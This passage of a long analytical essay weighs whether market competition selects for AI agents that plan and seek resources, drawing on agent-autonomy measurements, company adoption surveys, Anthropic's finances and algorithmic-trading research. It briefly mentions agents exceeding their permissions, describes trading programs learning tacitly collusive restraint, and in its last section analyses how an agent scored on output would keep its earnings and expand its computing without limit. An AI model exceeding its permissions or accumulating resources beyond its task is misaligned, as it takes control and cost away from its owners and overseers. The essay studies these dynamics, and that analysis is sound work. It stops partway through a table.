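The length of the tasks a system can complete is indirect evidence of planning, because one uncorrected mistake can spoil a long task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

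*Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025) cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, while METR's later table shows it doubling every 89 days since 2024. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks can't reliably measure the newest models.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most customers. If a model that completes five-hour tasks half the time were equally likely to fail at any point in its work, it would complete one-hour tasks 87 per cent of the time and tasks of about four minutes 99 per cent of the time. A company that can't tolerate failure might therefore buy the model only for tasks much shorter than its five-hour horizon.

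The horizon also doesn't measure how long agents run in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares METR's result for Opus 4.5 with records from Claude Code, where the median turn (an uninterrupted stretch of work) lasts about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile is around 42 minutes. But METR reports how long the tasks would take a person, while Anthropic times the software, which may work much faster. METR's tests also leave out human interruptions and real consequences.

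### How widely companies use agents

In May and June 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI. It defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers with those from a year earlier. Large organisations here are those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion.

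| Furthest stage reached with agents | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling them | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Piloting | 18% | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| Experimenting | 25% | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| Not using them | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

Among large organisations, the share scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points, but the share not using agents fell by only 3. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from organisations that had already started using them. An organisation can count as "scaling" agents if only one department does so, and no more than 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling them in any given business function. Chatbots remained the most widely scaled kind of AI, at 47 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for agents and a similar share for coding agents.

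The share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI was 37 per cent, about the same as the 39 per cent that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found in the previous survey. This is weaker evidence against agents than it seems, because the share of organisations scaling agents rose only from about 23 to 29 per cent, when the two sizes of organisation are weighted by their numbers in the 2026 sample. Even if every organisation behind that increase had just begun to profit from AI, the profit figure would have risen by only about 5 points, and many of them may already have been profiting from chatbots.

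Tinkoff and colleagues identify a small group of 92 "high performers", which attribute at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and call its value significant. Forty per cent of them are scaling agents other than coding agents, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. But nearly three-quarters of the high performers also redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others, so using agents may be as much a sign of a well-run company as a cause of its profits.

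### How much people delegate

People delegate more in software than in any other field. Software accounted for nearly half of the almost one million tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) that Anthropic sampled from outside developers' use of its models. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

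Shahidi and colleagues expected agents to gain ground first in markets where people already hire human agents, such as property, job search and some investments. Early data suggest that agents gained ground first in coding instead, possibly because programmers can test code and undo a bad change, which lowers the loss from an error that nobody catches at first. A smaller loss (L) makes it easier to meet the earlier condition for dropping approval, a > e × k × L.

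Programmers require manual approval less often as they gain experience, as Gwern had expected. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic infers that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, although users can also interrupt out of impatience.

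Outside Claude Code, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest ones (87 per cent), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. These figures come from a company that sells agents and used its own model to classify the calls. They also cover single actions, so they could miss a human review at the end of a task.

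### What customers and investors paid for

Anthropic's revenue is a rough guide to demand for agents because the company focused early on coding models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports the following revenues and losses from the company's stock-market listing documents. The last column shows total operating costs, calculated as revenue plus operating loss.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue |
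|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |

Much of the growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. The totals also include chat subscriptions and simple requests to the models, so they overstate revenue from agents. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code alone had reached an annual revenue rate of 1 billion dollars, six months after its general release.

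Spending is very uneven. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 customers spend over 100,000 dollars, while business users who don't write code average less than 75 dollars a month. Whether agents are ahead of chat depends on the measure, since chat reaches more organisations but coding agents probably bring in far more money per user.

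According to the table, customers paid for about a ninth of Anthropic's operating costs in 2024, and investors covered the rest. A company with such funding can keep developing a product, such as an agent, that would fail if it had to cover its own costs. By the first half of 2026, customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs, so their choices now matter much more to the company's survival.

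### Whether the market selected for agency

If customers had selected for agency, plain assistants should have lost users or funding, and companies should have copied the features of successful agents.

Assistants kept their users as companies introduced agents. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. ChatGPT had gained agent features by the second date, so the increase doesn't measure chat use alone, but McKinsey asked about chatbots and agents separately and still found that chatbots were more widely used.

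Packaged software may be losing sales to coding agents. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Agents took these sales from tools, but the program a coding agent writes may itself be an ordinary tool, such as a form that calculates delivery charges, so the organisation could end up with one agent and several new tools.

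There is better evidence that developers copied one another's products. Within four months of Claude Code's first release, OpenAI and Google had also released coding agents that ran from the command line. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) groups OpenAI's dots with Meta's Muse and Grok Bot as always-on assistants. 聯合新聞網 reports that Anthropic introduced tools for meetings, whiteboards and spreadsheets in November 2026, weeks after OpenAI launched its own workplace tools.

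Competitive selection can spread a feature only after it has succeeded somewhere. Muse and dots both came out in September 2026, too close together for either company to have copied the other after seeing its product sell. Their engineers were probably betting on the same idea or reacting to an announcement.

The Price equation separates change caused by some variants being copied more than others from change in the variants themselves. Most of the shift to agents seems to be the second kind, because companies added agent features to assistants that were already popular. OpenAI, for example, made ChatGPT more agentic without first losing its users to a more agentic product. Competition can still cause such changes, since engineers watch their rivals, even if agents don't push assistants out of the market.

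Customers have also rejected agent features. OpenAI tried to earn commissions by letting users buy goods inside ChatGPT, but the results were poor and it ended the plan, including the checkout, in March 2026. In this case, the market selected against a more agentic product. By November, however, OpenAI had announced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots make purchases (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, 20 November). A company can decide to retry a failed feature, whereas a failed variant in nature has to arise again by chance.

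Some of the clearest competitive selection has been for better models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, which was slow for the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slower growth partly to users' dislike of three Opus models and to an impressive rival model from OpenAI, though data-retention problems and the season may also have contributed. The two companies sold all of these models for both chat and agents, so customers who switched between them were not choosing more or less agency.

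Laboratories wanted to build agents years before there was a market for them or anyone knew whether they would be profitable. In 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training AI to use games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. In 2021, it trained a version of GPT-3 to browse the web and answer questions using what it found.

### AutoGPT's early failure

AutoGPT helps to separate these explanations because it was an early version of a design that later succeeded, yet it failed. The program prompted GPT-4 for a next step, carried it out, added the result to the next prompt and repeated the process. It became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks of its release in March 2023. Users found that it was expensive and often repeated itself or strayed from the goal, and enthusiasm faded within months.

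Customers seem to have rejected the agents of 2023 because of the models, rather than because they disliked delegating. Claude Code uses much the same loop as those agents, in which a model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Customers adopted it, which they should not have done if delegating itself had put them off.

A rough calculation illustrates how much better and cheaper models could lower the cost of agent work. If a job takes 50 steps, and at each step the program sends the model 6,000 tokens and gets 500 back, the run would cost 10.50 dollars at GPT-4's launch prices. If each step succeeded 95 per cent of the time and nothing repaired the errors, only 8 per cent of runs would succeed, and each completed job would cost about 137 dollars. Muse Ember, a small model that Meta released in November 2026 for routine agent work, costs 10 cents per million input tokens and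 50 cents per million output tokens, according to ETV Bharat. At those prices, the same run would cost about 4 cents. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time, 61 per cent of runs would succeed, and each completed job would cost about 7 cents.

The success rates are assumptions, and a difficult job would need a more expensive model than Ember. But lower prices and fewer errors multiply each other's effect, so a useless design can become useful and cheap in a few years without any change to the loop.

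Better models only partly explain why Claude Code worked better than AutoGPT. AutoGPT accepted almost any goal, while Claude Code began with programming, where tests can expose mistakes. Developers had also trained the newer models to use tools. Running AutoGPT's original code with a 2026 model, and Claude Code with GPT-4, would better separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

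How long people let agents work also depends on more than capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic points out that they grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that trust and more ambitious projects also contributed. The longest turns shortened somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

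Each explanation therefore accounts for part of the shift. Laboratories chose the goal, and investors paid for years of losses. Better models made the old agent loop workable, and customers decided where agents spread first. If competition had been the only cause, agents would probably have come later, since AutoGPT's failure would have given companies a good reason to stop.

### What holds agents back

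Computing has become cheaper per token, but agents use many more tokens. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, notes that use has grown faster than prices have fallen. About one respondent in five said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Roughly one in ten reported this for chatbots, with similar shares for agents and coding agents. Since fewer than half as many organisations have scaled agents as have scaled chatbots, cost probably limits agents more. The pressure may ease. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, tasks cost customers 40 per cent less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5.

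Bryan thinks the harder obstacles to using agents lie outside the software. A worker can try a chatbot on their own, but an agent that negotiates purchases needs information from other departments, where some staff may have reasons to mislead it. Suppliers, customers and regulators must also permit it to act. Bryan compares agents to electricity and motor vehicles on farms. Electricity lit farmhouses and motor vehicles shortened the trip to market long before farms had electric pumps, suitable tractors and people to repair them.

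The adoption figures are consistent with this. METR's time horizon grew from about two hours in mid-2025 to at least 16 by spring 2026, while the share of large organisations scaling agents rose by only half and the share of smaller ones barely moved. But large organisations are moving faster even though they usually have more departments and rules to change, so money and technical staff may matter more than organisational simplicity.

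Liability adds to the delay. Bryan imagines two agents negotiating a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any person could understand. Somebody still has to sign it, and it isn't clear that the signer should be liable for its terms. Shivam lists liability among the questions still open for 2027, along with when human approval should be mandatory. Until courts or legislators settle these questions, a cautious company has a reason to keep a person in charge of large purchases, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

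Other companies can also block an agent. Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in the 13 November issue of *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that United Airlines and eBay were among those that moved to block AI agents in November 2026. Shahidi and colleagues had identified this choice between admitting and excluding rivals' agents as one factor that would shape the industry. A shopping site that earns money from advertisements has little reason to admit a buyer that never looks at them. Such sites can select against agents even when the agents' users are satisfied.

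Consumers are more willing to delegate some steps than others. In PYMNTS's own research, 62 per cent of American consumers expected to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years. Its chief executive, Karen Webster, thinks they mostly want better browsing, and compares letting an agent choose and pay to handing all your keys to a valet you don't know. OpenAI says that dots have become less likely to ask for permission a user has already given, but still check before important actions. The incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions give customers another reason to insist on those checks.

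### Agents inside assistants

Agents have mostly become part of assistants. OpenAI put Operator's browser into ChatGPT and offers dots to existing subscribers. Google and Apple are adding actions to the assistants already on people's phones. In programming, agents are separate products used alongside assistants, and a developer may use Claude Code to fix a bug and a chat window to ask about it. There is little sign that agents have replaced assistants in general use.

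Building agents into assistants also changes what customers can select. Someone who pays 20 dollars a month for better answers now gets a dot as well, whether or not they would have bought one separately. Agency then becomes a correlated trait, which can spread because it is bundled with something customers want. OpenAI can still see how often subscribers use their dots, but it can learn little from a rise in subscriptions about whether they wanted an agent.

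## Whether algorithmic trading selected for speed or for strategy

Financial markets are a clearer test of what competition favours than sales of AI assistants with built-in agents. Trading programs have competed against one another for decades, every trade ends in a profit or a loss, and a firm can shut down a losing program within a day. If competition tends to produce programs that plan, some of the first should have appeared in trading.

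This test is difficult because trading firms keep their code secret. Outsiders can see how fast the programs react and how much the firms earn, but they have to infer how the programs choose trades. Rivals also can only guess at a profitable program from its orders, while the firm that owns it can copy it exactly.

### The market selection hypothesis

According to the *market selection hypothesis*, competition removes firms and investors that behave irrationally, until the survivors act as if they were maximizing profit with correct beliefs. Milton Friedman used the idea in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. In 1964, Paul Cootner applied it to investors, arguing that people who forecast better grow richer, so their forecasts influence prices more. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews what later economists could prove.

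Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on an event that happens 60 per cent of the time. Trader A believes the true figure, while trader B believes it is 50 per cent, and each divides all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to those beliefs. B's wealth typically shrinks by about 2 per cent per round relative to A's, so after 100 rounds B has about 13 cents for every dollar A has.

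The general result requires complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible event. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that a trader's survival in such markets depends only on how accurate their beliefs are and how much they value the future. A patient trader can therefore outlast a more accurate one. If A spends 4 per cent of their wealth each round and B spends 1 per cent, then relative to A, B gains about 3 per cent per round by saving and loses 2 per cent by forecasting worse, so B eventually owns nearly everything.

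In incomplete markets, if optimists push up the price of an asset, rational traders may decide to consume more now and save less. Blume and Easley explain that this choice is optimal for those traders but can drive them out of the market.

A trader can also forecast correctly and go broke by betting too much. If an even-money bet wins 60 per cent of the time, staking everything maximizes expected profit, but the first loss takes all the trader's money, and the chance of surviving ten bets is 0.6 per cent. Staking half each time still has a positive expected profit, but a trader who does so typically loses 97 per cent of their money over 100 bets. Under the *Kelly rule*, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth, the trader stakes a fifth each time and typically multiplies their money by 7.5 over the same 100 bets.

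Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found a similar conflict for firms. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses can bankrupt it. A firm trying to maximize its chance of survival would follow different rules. Similarly, the services with twenty days' cash outlasted those with five.

Information costs money too, and economists have found that traders who pay for it do not always drive out those who don't, because the others can infer some of it from prices for free. A market could therefore permanently contain both careful forecasters and traders who follow simple rules. None of these results requires traders to plan, because the hypothesis concerns how survivors behave and, as Alchian stressed, they may have come to behave that way by luck.

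### Races lasting millionths of a second

Firms competed to exploit brief price gaps between linked assets, such as a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares and a fund that holds those shares. The two prices move together over minutes, but over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second) one can change before the other. A program that detects a rise in the futures price can sell the futures and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

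Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied these gaps in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the gaps' profitability stayed constant, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Faster programs had shortened the gaps, and a firm had to match its rivals' speed just to keep its share of the profits.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) later measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using the messages that traders sent to the exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Ordinary market records show only completed trades and standing orders, so they leave out traders who arrived too late. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes the sample as 2.2 billion messages about the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized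 London-listed companies, over 43 trading days in 2015.

Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, which covers the largest of these companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), enough time for light to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of all wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a *tick*, the smallest amount by which a price can change.

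These small prizes add up because there are so many. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act as a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 pence on every £10,000, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. They also estimate that a market design without such races would cut the cost of liquidity (the cost of finding someone to trade with at a good price) by 17 per cent.

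Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, found that differences in relative *latency*, the delay before a firm reacts compared with its competitors, accounted for large differences in trading performance, with faster firms doing better. Firms that moved up the speed ranking by upgrading *colocation*, placing their computers next to the exchange's own, also improved their results. These upgrades are better evidence of the effect of speed than a comparison of fast and slow firms, because much else about the firm stays the same. However, a firm might improve its strategies at the same time as its connection.

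Some evidence also points to selection among firms. An earlier version of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* reports that new entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the industry. Over five years, the leading firms' share of revenue and volume did not decline.

A program that must react in 10 microseconds has very little time to compare possible futures, so somebody usually has to prepare its response in advance. These studies compare high-frequency traders with each other, so they show that speed matters within high-frequency trading but provide much less evidence about whether a fast firm would outperform a patient investor who studies companies for months.

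### Random traders and a patient program

Experiments on artificial markets separate the quality of a program's trading rule from the speed of its connection. Most use a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and can accept each other's offers at any time.

The least intelligent traders in this literature name prices at random. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, restricted theirs only by barring buyers from paying more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their costs. That was enough to bring the market close to 100 per cent efficiency, meaning the traders together earned nearly the highest total profit possible.

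Random trading can make a market highly efficient while earning the trader little. Suppose a buyer values a cartridge at 12 dollars and a seller can supply it for 8. Any price in between creates a total gain of 4 dollars, so the market is equally efficient at 8.10 and at 11.90. A random seller might accept 8.10 and receive only 10 cents of the gain. Selection acts on individual profits, and Posada and López-Paredes (2008) point out in *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions* that random traders earn little when they compete with programs that learn.

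In a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in 1990 and 1991, 30 programs traded against one another for prizes proportional to each program's profit. Some entries used statistics to predict prices, some calculated an optimal bid, and others learned as they went. *Characterizing effective trading strategies. Insights from a computerized double auction tournament* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) reports that a simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed all of these approaches across a wide range of markets.

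The winning program, submitted by Todd Kaplan, spent most of its time doing nothing, according to *BSE* (2018), a guide to a simulated stock exchange. It traded when the market was about to close, or when the *spread*, the gap between the best price a buyer offered and the best price a seller asked, was small enough. By then, other programs had found a reasonable price. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) attributes Kaplan's success to patience and says the runner-up used a very similar strategy.

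The patience came from Kaplan, who had foreseen how other programs would behave and reduced his conclusion to a few conditions for his program to check. The program resembles the cheap script a company might write after watching a purchasing agent solve a problem, except that here a person did the planning.

How well waiting works also depends on what other traders do. Posada and López-Paredes describe traders like Kaplan's as parasites, because they accept other traders' offers and never make any. These parasites earn more than learning programs while there are plenty of offers to accept, but if every trader waits, nobody trades. Competition can therefore increase the share of parasites only up to a point.

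In their own simulations, traders chose among Kaplan's strategy and two learning strategies. Some chose by imitating traders who had done well, and others by looking at their own past results. When traders relied on their own results, prices always settled at the competitive level and the market was more efficient than under imitation. Imitating successful traders works poorly when their strategy succeeds only because few others use it.

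### Charging for computing time

Most such experiments gave every program the same number of turns, however long each took to compute. In *Fools Rush In*, Hanifan and Cartlidge (2019) measured how long five well-known trading programs took, then let the faster ones act more often.

| Program | How it sets a buyer's price | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Giveaway | Offers the most it may pay | 4.2 microseconds |
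| Shaver | Offers one tick more than the best current bid | 6.9 microseconds |
| Constrained random trader | Picks any price up to its limit | 7.1 microseconds |
| Zero Intelligence Plus | Adjusts its profit margin after each market event | 8.4 microseconds |
| Adaptive-Aggressive | Also estimates the price at which the market will settle | 9.5 microseconds |

The Adaptive-Aggressive trading strategy had for years been considered the best published one. When both strategies got equal turns, it earned significantly more than Shaver. When Hanifan and Cartlidge allotted turns by measured speed, Shaver acted about 1.4 times as often as Adaptive-Aggressive and earned significantly more, although it learned nothing and made no forecasts.

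Speed alone didn't explain who won. Most of the other pairings showed no significant difference under measured speeds. In a separate test, Shaver did better when it was slower than Giveaway, because it could react to Giveaway's generous offers after they appeared. The measured times also apply only to one set of programs. If a firm rewrote Adaptive-Aggressive to run faster, the result might change back.

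Even when computing time wasn't penalized, the more sophisticated strategy, Adaptive-Aggressive, didn't always win. In *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, Cliff ran more than 3.4 million simulated sessions in which supply and demand changed over time, and simpler strategies routinely outperformed Adaptive-Aggressive.

GDX is the closest to a planner in this family because it chooses prices to maximize its total profit over time instead of its profit on the next trade. In tests that ignored computing time, it beat several rivals, including a version of Adaptive-Aggressive, in complex markets. But it takes roughly ten times as long to compute as Adaptive-Aggressive. Hanifan and Cartlidge expect that GDX would fall behind Shaver if computing time were counted, but they didn't test this.

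A trader may also have to finish an order before the market closes. In *Time Matters*, Hanifan, Watson and colleagues (2021) gave Zero Intelligence Plus an extra setting that made it trade more urgently as time ran out, and its profits rose significantly. One added setting can therefore let a program respond usefully to a deadline without simulating the consequences of missing it.

### What fifty microseconds of analysis is worth

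Suppose a simple rule picks the right direction for a trade 55 per cent of the time, and 50 microseconds of further analysis raises this to 60 per cent. A correct trade earns 100 dollars and a wrong one loses 100. The simple rule then earns an average of 10 dollars per trade, and the further analysis raises this to 20.

If an extra analysis takes 50 microseconds and raises the profit on a trade from 10 dollars to 20 before computing costs, its value depends on how long the opportunity lasts. In a race that lasts 10 microseconds, the analysis would finish 40 microseconds too late and the firm would earn nothing. If the firm can open the trade at any point during the next hour, the delay uses one part in 72 million of the time available. Even if the extra computing cost 2 dollars per trade, the firm would earn 18 dollars instead of 10.

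The time that separates these cases can be surprisingly short. Suppose the simple rule takes 5 microseconds and opportunities close at random after some average time.

| Average life of an opportunity | Simple rule earns | Analysis earns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | $6.07 | $0.13 |
| 65 microseconds | $9.26 | $9.27 |
| 1 millisecond | $9.95 | $19.02 |
| 1 hour | $10.00 | $20.00 |

On these numbers, the analysis is worth the delay if opportunities last more than about 65 microseconds on average. That would be true in most of finance, and even for the 7-millisecond gaps of 2011.

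The table leaves out rivals, though. If the first trader to arrive takes the whole profit, a price gap that would have lasted an hour lasts only until the fastest program reaches it. Analysis is profitable when it reveals information the fast programs lack, because they then leave the opportunity alone. A program that calculates from a company's accounts that the shares are underpriced can take 50 microseconds, or a week, if nobody else has reached the same conclusion.

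### Learning traders that keep prices favourable

Some of the best evidence for strategic behaviour among trading programs comes from simulations of traders with private information. These traders have a reason to keep their orders small, because a large order moves the price and reveals what they know. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied whether programs that learn by trial and error would jointly keep their orders small.

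Suppose two traders know that a share priced at 100 dollars is really worth 101. Every share they buy raises the price by 1 cent, and both pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys 33 shares, the price rises by 66 cents and each earns 11.22 dollars. Neither could earn more by changing only its own order. If each buys 25, the price rises by 50 cents and each earns 12.50. But if one buys 37 while the other buys 25, the first earns 14.06 and the second earns 9.50. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both earn more if they both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more.

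Dou and colleagues first worked out when traders in a theoretical market could sustain such restraint. They then replaced those traders with learning programs, according to the abstract of their NBER version. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a set of slides discussing the work, Yang (2025) says the programs used Q-learning and played a repeated version of a trading game that the economist Albert Kyle introduced in 1985. The programs earned more than would be expected under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent.

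One of the two ways this could happen was through a *price-trigger strategy*, in which a trader places small orders while prices stay in the range those orders would produce, and trades heavily for a while if prices leave it. A program that places a larger order earns 14.06 dollars once, then loses money over the following rounds. Q-learning can credit an action with later rewards, so the program can learn to avoid the larger order.

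The other way depends on faulty learning. Suppose a trading program places a large order and loses money because of other people's random orders. The program lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If a small order does well by luck, the estimate is corrected, because the program keeps placing small orders and their average profit falls. If all the programs learn this way, they can all become cautious without any threat of retaliation. In Yang's terms, the outcome is an experience-based equilibrium.

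In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objected to calling this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the study's abstract denies that there was one. His objection concerns the label, which doesn't change the extra profit. Selection depends on that profit, so a firm that kept its most profitable programs could end up with ones that trade with restraint, even if nobody at the firm wanted to limit competition.

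These traders learned only from the results of their own past orders, so they were not planners in the strict sense but what Dennett calls Skinnerian creatures. If a regulator banned retaliation overnight, they would have to relearn the value of a large order by trying it. The simulations also have no selection step that copies the richest traders, so they show what learning can produce in a market but not what competition among firms would keep.

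### Longer trades and larger models

Trading firms have also invested heavily in forecasts that stay useful for longer than a speed race lasts. XTX Markets, a London firm that uses machine learning to forecast prices, announced in January 2025 that it would spend more than a billion euros on data centres in Finland. A firm that wanted only to win 10-microsecond races would spend on shorter cables and faster chips beside the exchange. Training large forecasting models makes sense if some trades leave enough time to use their forecasts.

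The spending is weaker evidence of planning than of forecasting. A model can estimate from past prices alone that a share will rise over the next hour, and a fixed rule can then buy it. A planner would also predict how its own purchases would move the price, and might spread them over the day for that reason.

Language models can describe such plans in words, and people have begun to let them trade with real money. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the start-up Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished first, and four of the six lost money. The contest lasted about two weeks, which is too short to separate skill from luck.

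The earlier example shows roughly how long a fair contest would take. If a program that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 55 per cent of the time each make 100 trades of equal size, the worse program finishes ahead about one time in five. After 1,000 trades, it finishes ahead only about 1 per cent of the time. Making 1,000 trades would take six months at eight trades a day, whereas a firm in one race per minute on a single London stock could collect 1,000 results in about two days.

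Firms get much quicker and clearer feedback from markets about speed than about slow strategies. A firm that drops programs after a bad month will make few mistakes about software that competes on speed, but many about programs that trade once an hour.

### Niches and who keeps the money

Trading has selected for both speed and forecasting, in different parts of the market. Where the first program to act takes the profit, programs compete on reaction time and can do little computation at the moment of trading. Where an opportunity depends on information that rivals lack, a program can spend longer on analysis. Faster rivals also shortened the deadline from 97 milliseconds to 7 within six years.

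Exchange rules can also shift selection away from speed and toward strategy. Budish and colleagues propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. Arriving a few microseconds earlier would then rarely matter. An analysis that takes 50 microseconds could run 2,000 times in that interval, so a program too slow to profit under continuous trading could be profitable under batch auctions.

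One firm can also occupy several niches. Hanifan and Cartlidge suggest splitting a trading strategy into a slower process that sets a target price and a faster one that tries to trade at that price, perhaps by combining Zero Intelligence Plus with Shaver. An observer who timed the firm's orders would see only the faster process. Any planning might happen in the slower process or be done by the staff who chose and tested both programs.

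The firm also keeps the profits. A program that earns a million dollars today starts tomorrow with whatever capital its owners assign to it, which may be none. The owners decide whether to use the money for copies of that program, a faster connection, dividends, or a reserve against losses. The program's trades affect how much money the firm accumulates, but it can trade successfully without valuing money beyond those trades.

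## From planning to seeking resources

The third link in the argument is that planners favoured by selection will seek resources. The ability to plan is not enough for this, because a planner has a reason to gather extra money or computing power only if the extra would help its goal more than getting it would hinder that goal.

### When a planner stops buying

Suppose a purchasing agent has to find a supplier for one difficult order and can buy units of computing power for the search. Each unit halves the remaining chance of failure, so with k units the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^k. Each unit costs 5 per cent of the order's value.

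| Units bought | Chance of success | Added by the last unit | Value left after paying for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6.3% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 71.9% |

The agent buys four units and stops, because a fifth would add about 3 per cent and cost 5. If the order were worth ten times as much and computing cost the same, the agent would buy only seven.

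If the units are free to the agent and it maximises only its chance of success, it has no reason to stop, because every further unit raises that chance slightly. The twentieth unit adds only about one chance in a million, but if the company is paying, it has by then spent the order's entire value. Charging the agent even a thousandth of 1 per cent of the order's value per unit would make it stop at 16.

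The limit also disappears if the owner scores the agent on total output. It is still worth using only four units of computing on each order, but the agent can now use four more for every further order it finds. If orders are worth 100 dollars, four units cost 20 dollars and bring in 93.75 dollars on average. One success pays for enough computing to attempt five more orders, so an agent that can spend its own earnings has a reason to keep them. It would stop expanding only when orders ran out, computing became too expensive or somebody imposed a cap.

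The scoring rule also affects which agents a company copies. Suppose one agent buys four units of computing per order and another buys ten. The second completes more orders, 99.9 per cent against 93.8, but the first keeps more of the order's value after the computing bill, 73.8 per cent against 49.9. A company that scores agents by completed orders would therefore favour the second, even if it were a program with a fixed setting of ten units rather than a planner.

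### Gathering resources without wanting them

Through selection, systems far too simple to want anything can come to behave as if they wanted a resource. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) bred controllers that steered a simulated body around a dish containing food. Each controller was a set of 20 numbers with a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near the food. When a controller expired, a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen living one took over its body. The controllers received no reward and could not observe how long they had left.

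In a dish where the food sensor was useful, the founding controllers kept their bodies near the food about 3 per cent of the time. In three runs of 100 lifetimes, that share rose to 68, 74 and 86 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the best constant push that ignored the sensors. Shkolnikov then swapped left and right on the food sensor. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1 per cent, while those that kept mutating recovered to above 41 per cent.

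The recovery happened because controllers that responded better to the reversed sensor replaced the others, not because any controller worked out that left and right had been swapped. Shkolnikov calls the result an adaptive drive, but says the experiment does not demonstrate planning or self-preservation by an individual controller.

A system might gather money for any of three reasons, and they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

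| | Fixed setting | Built-in desire | Instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
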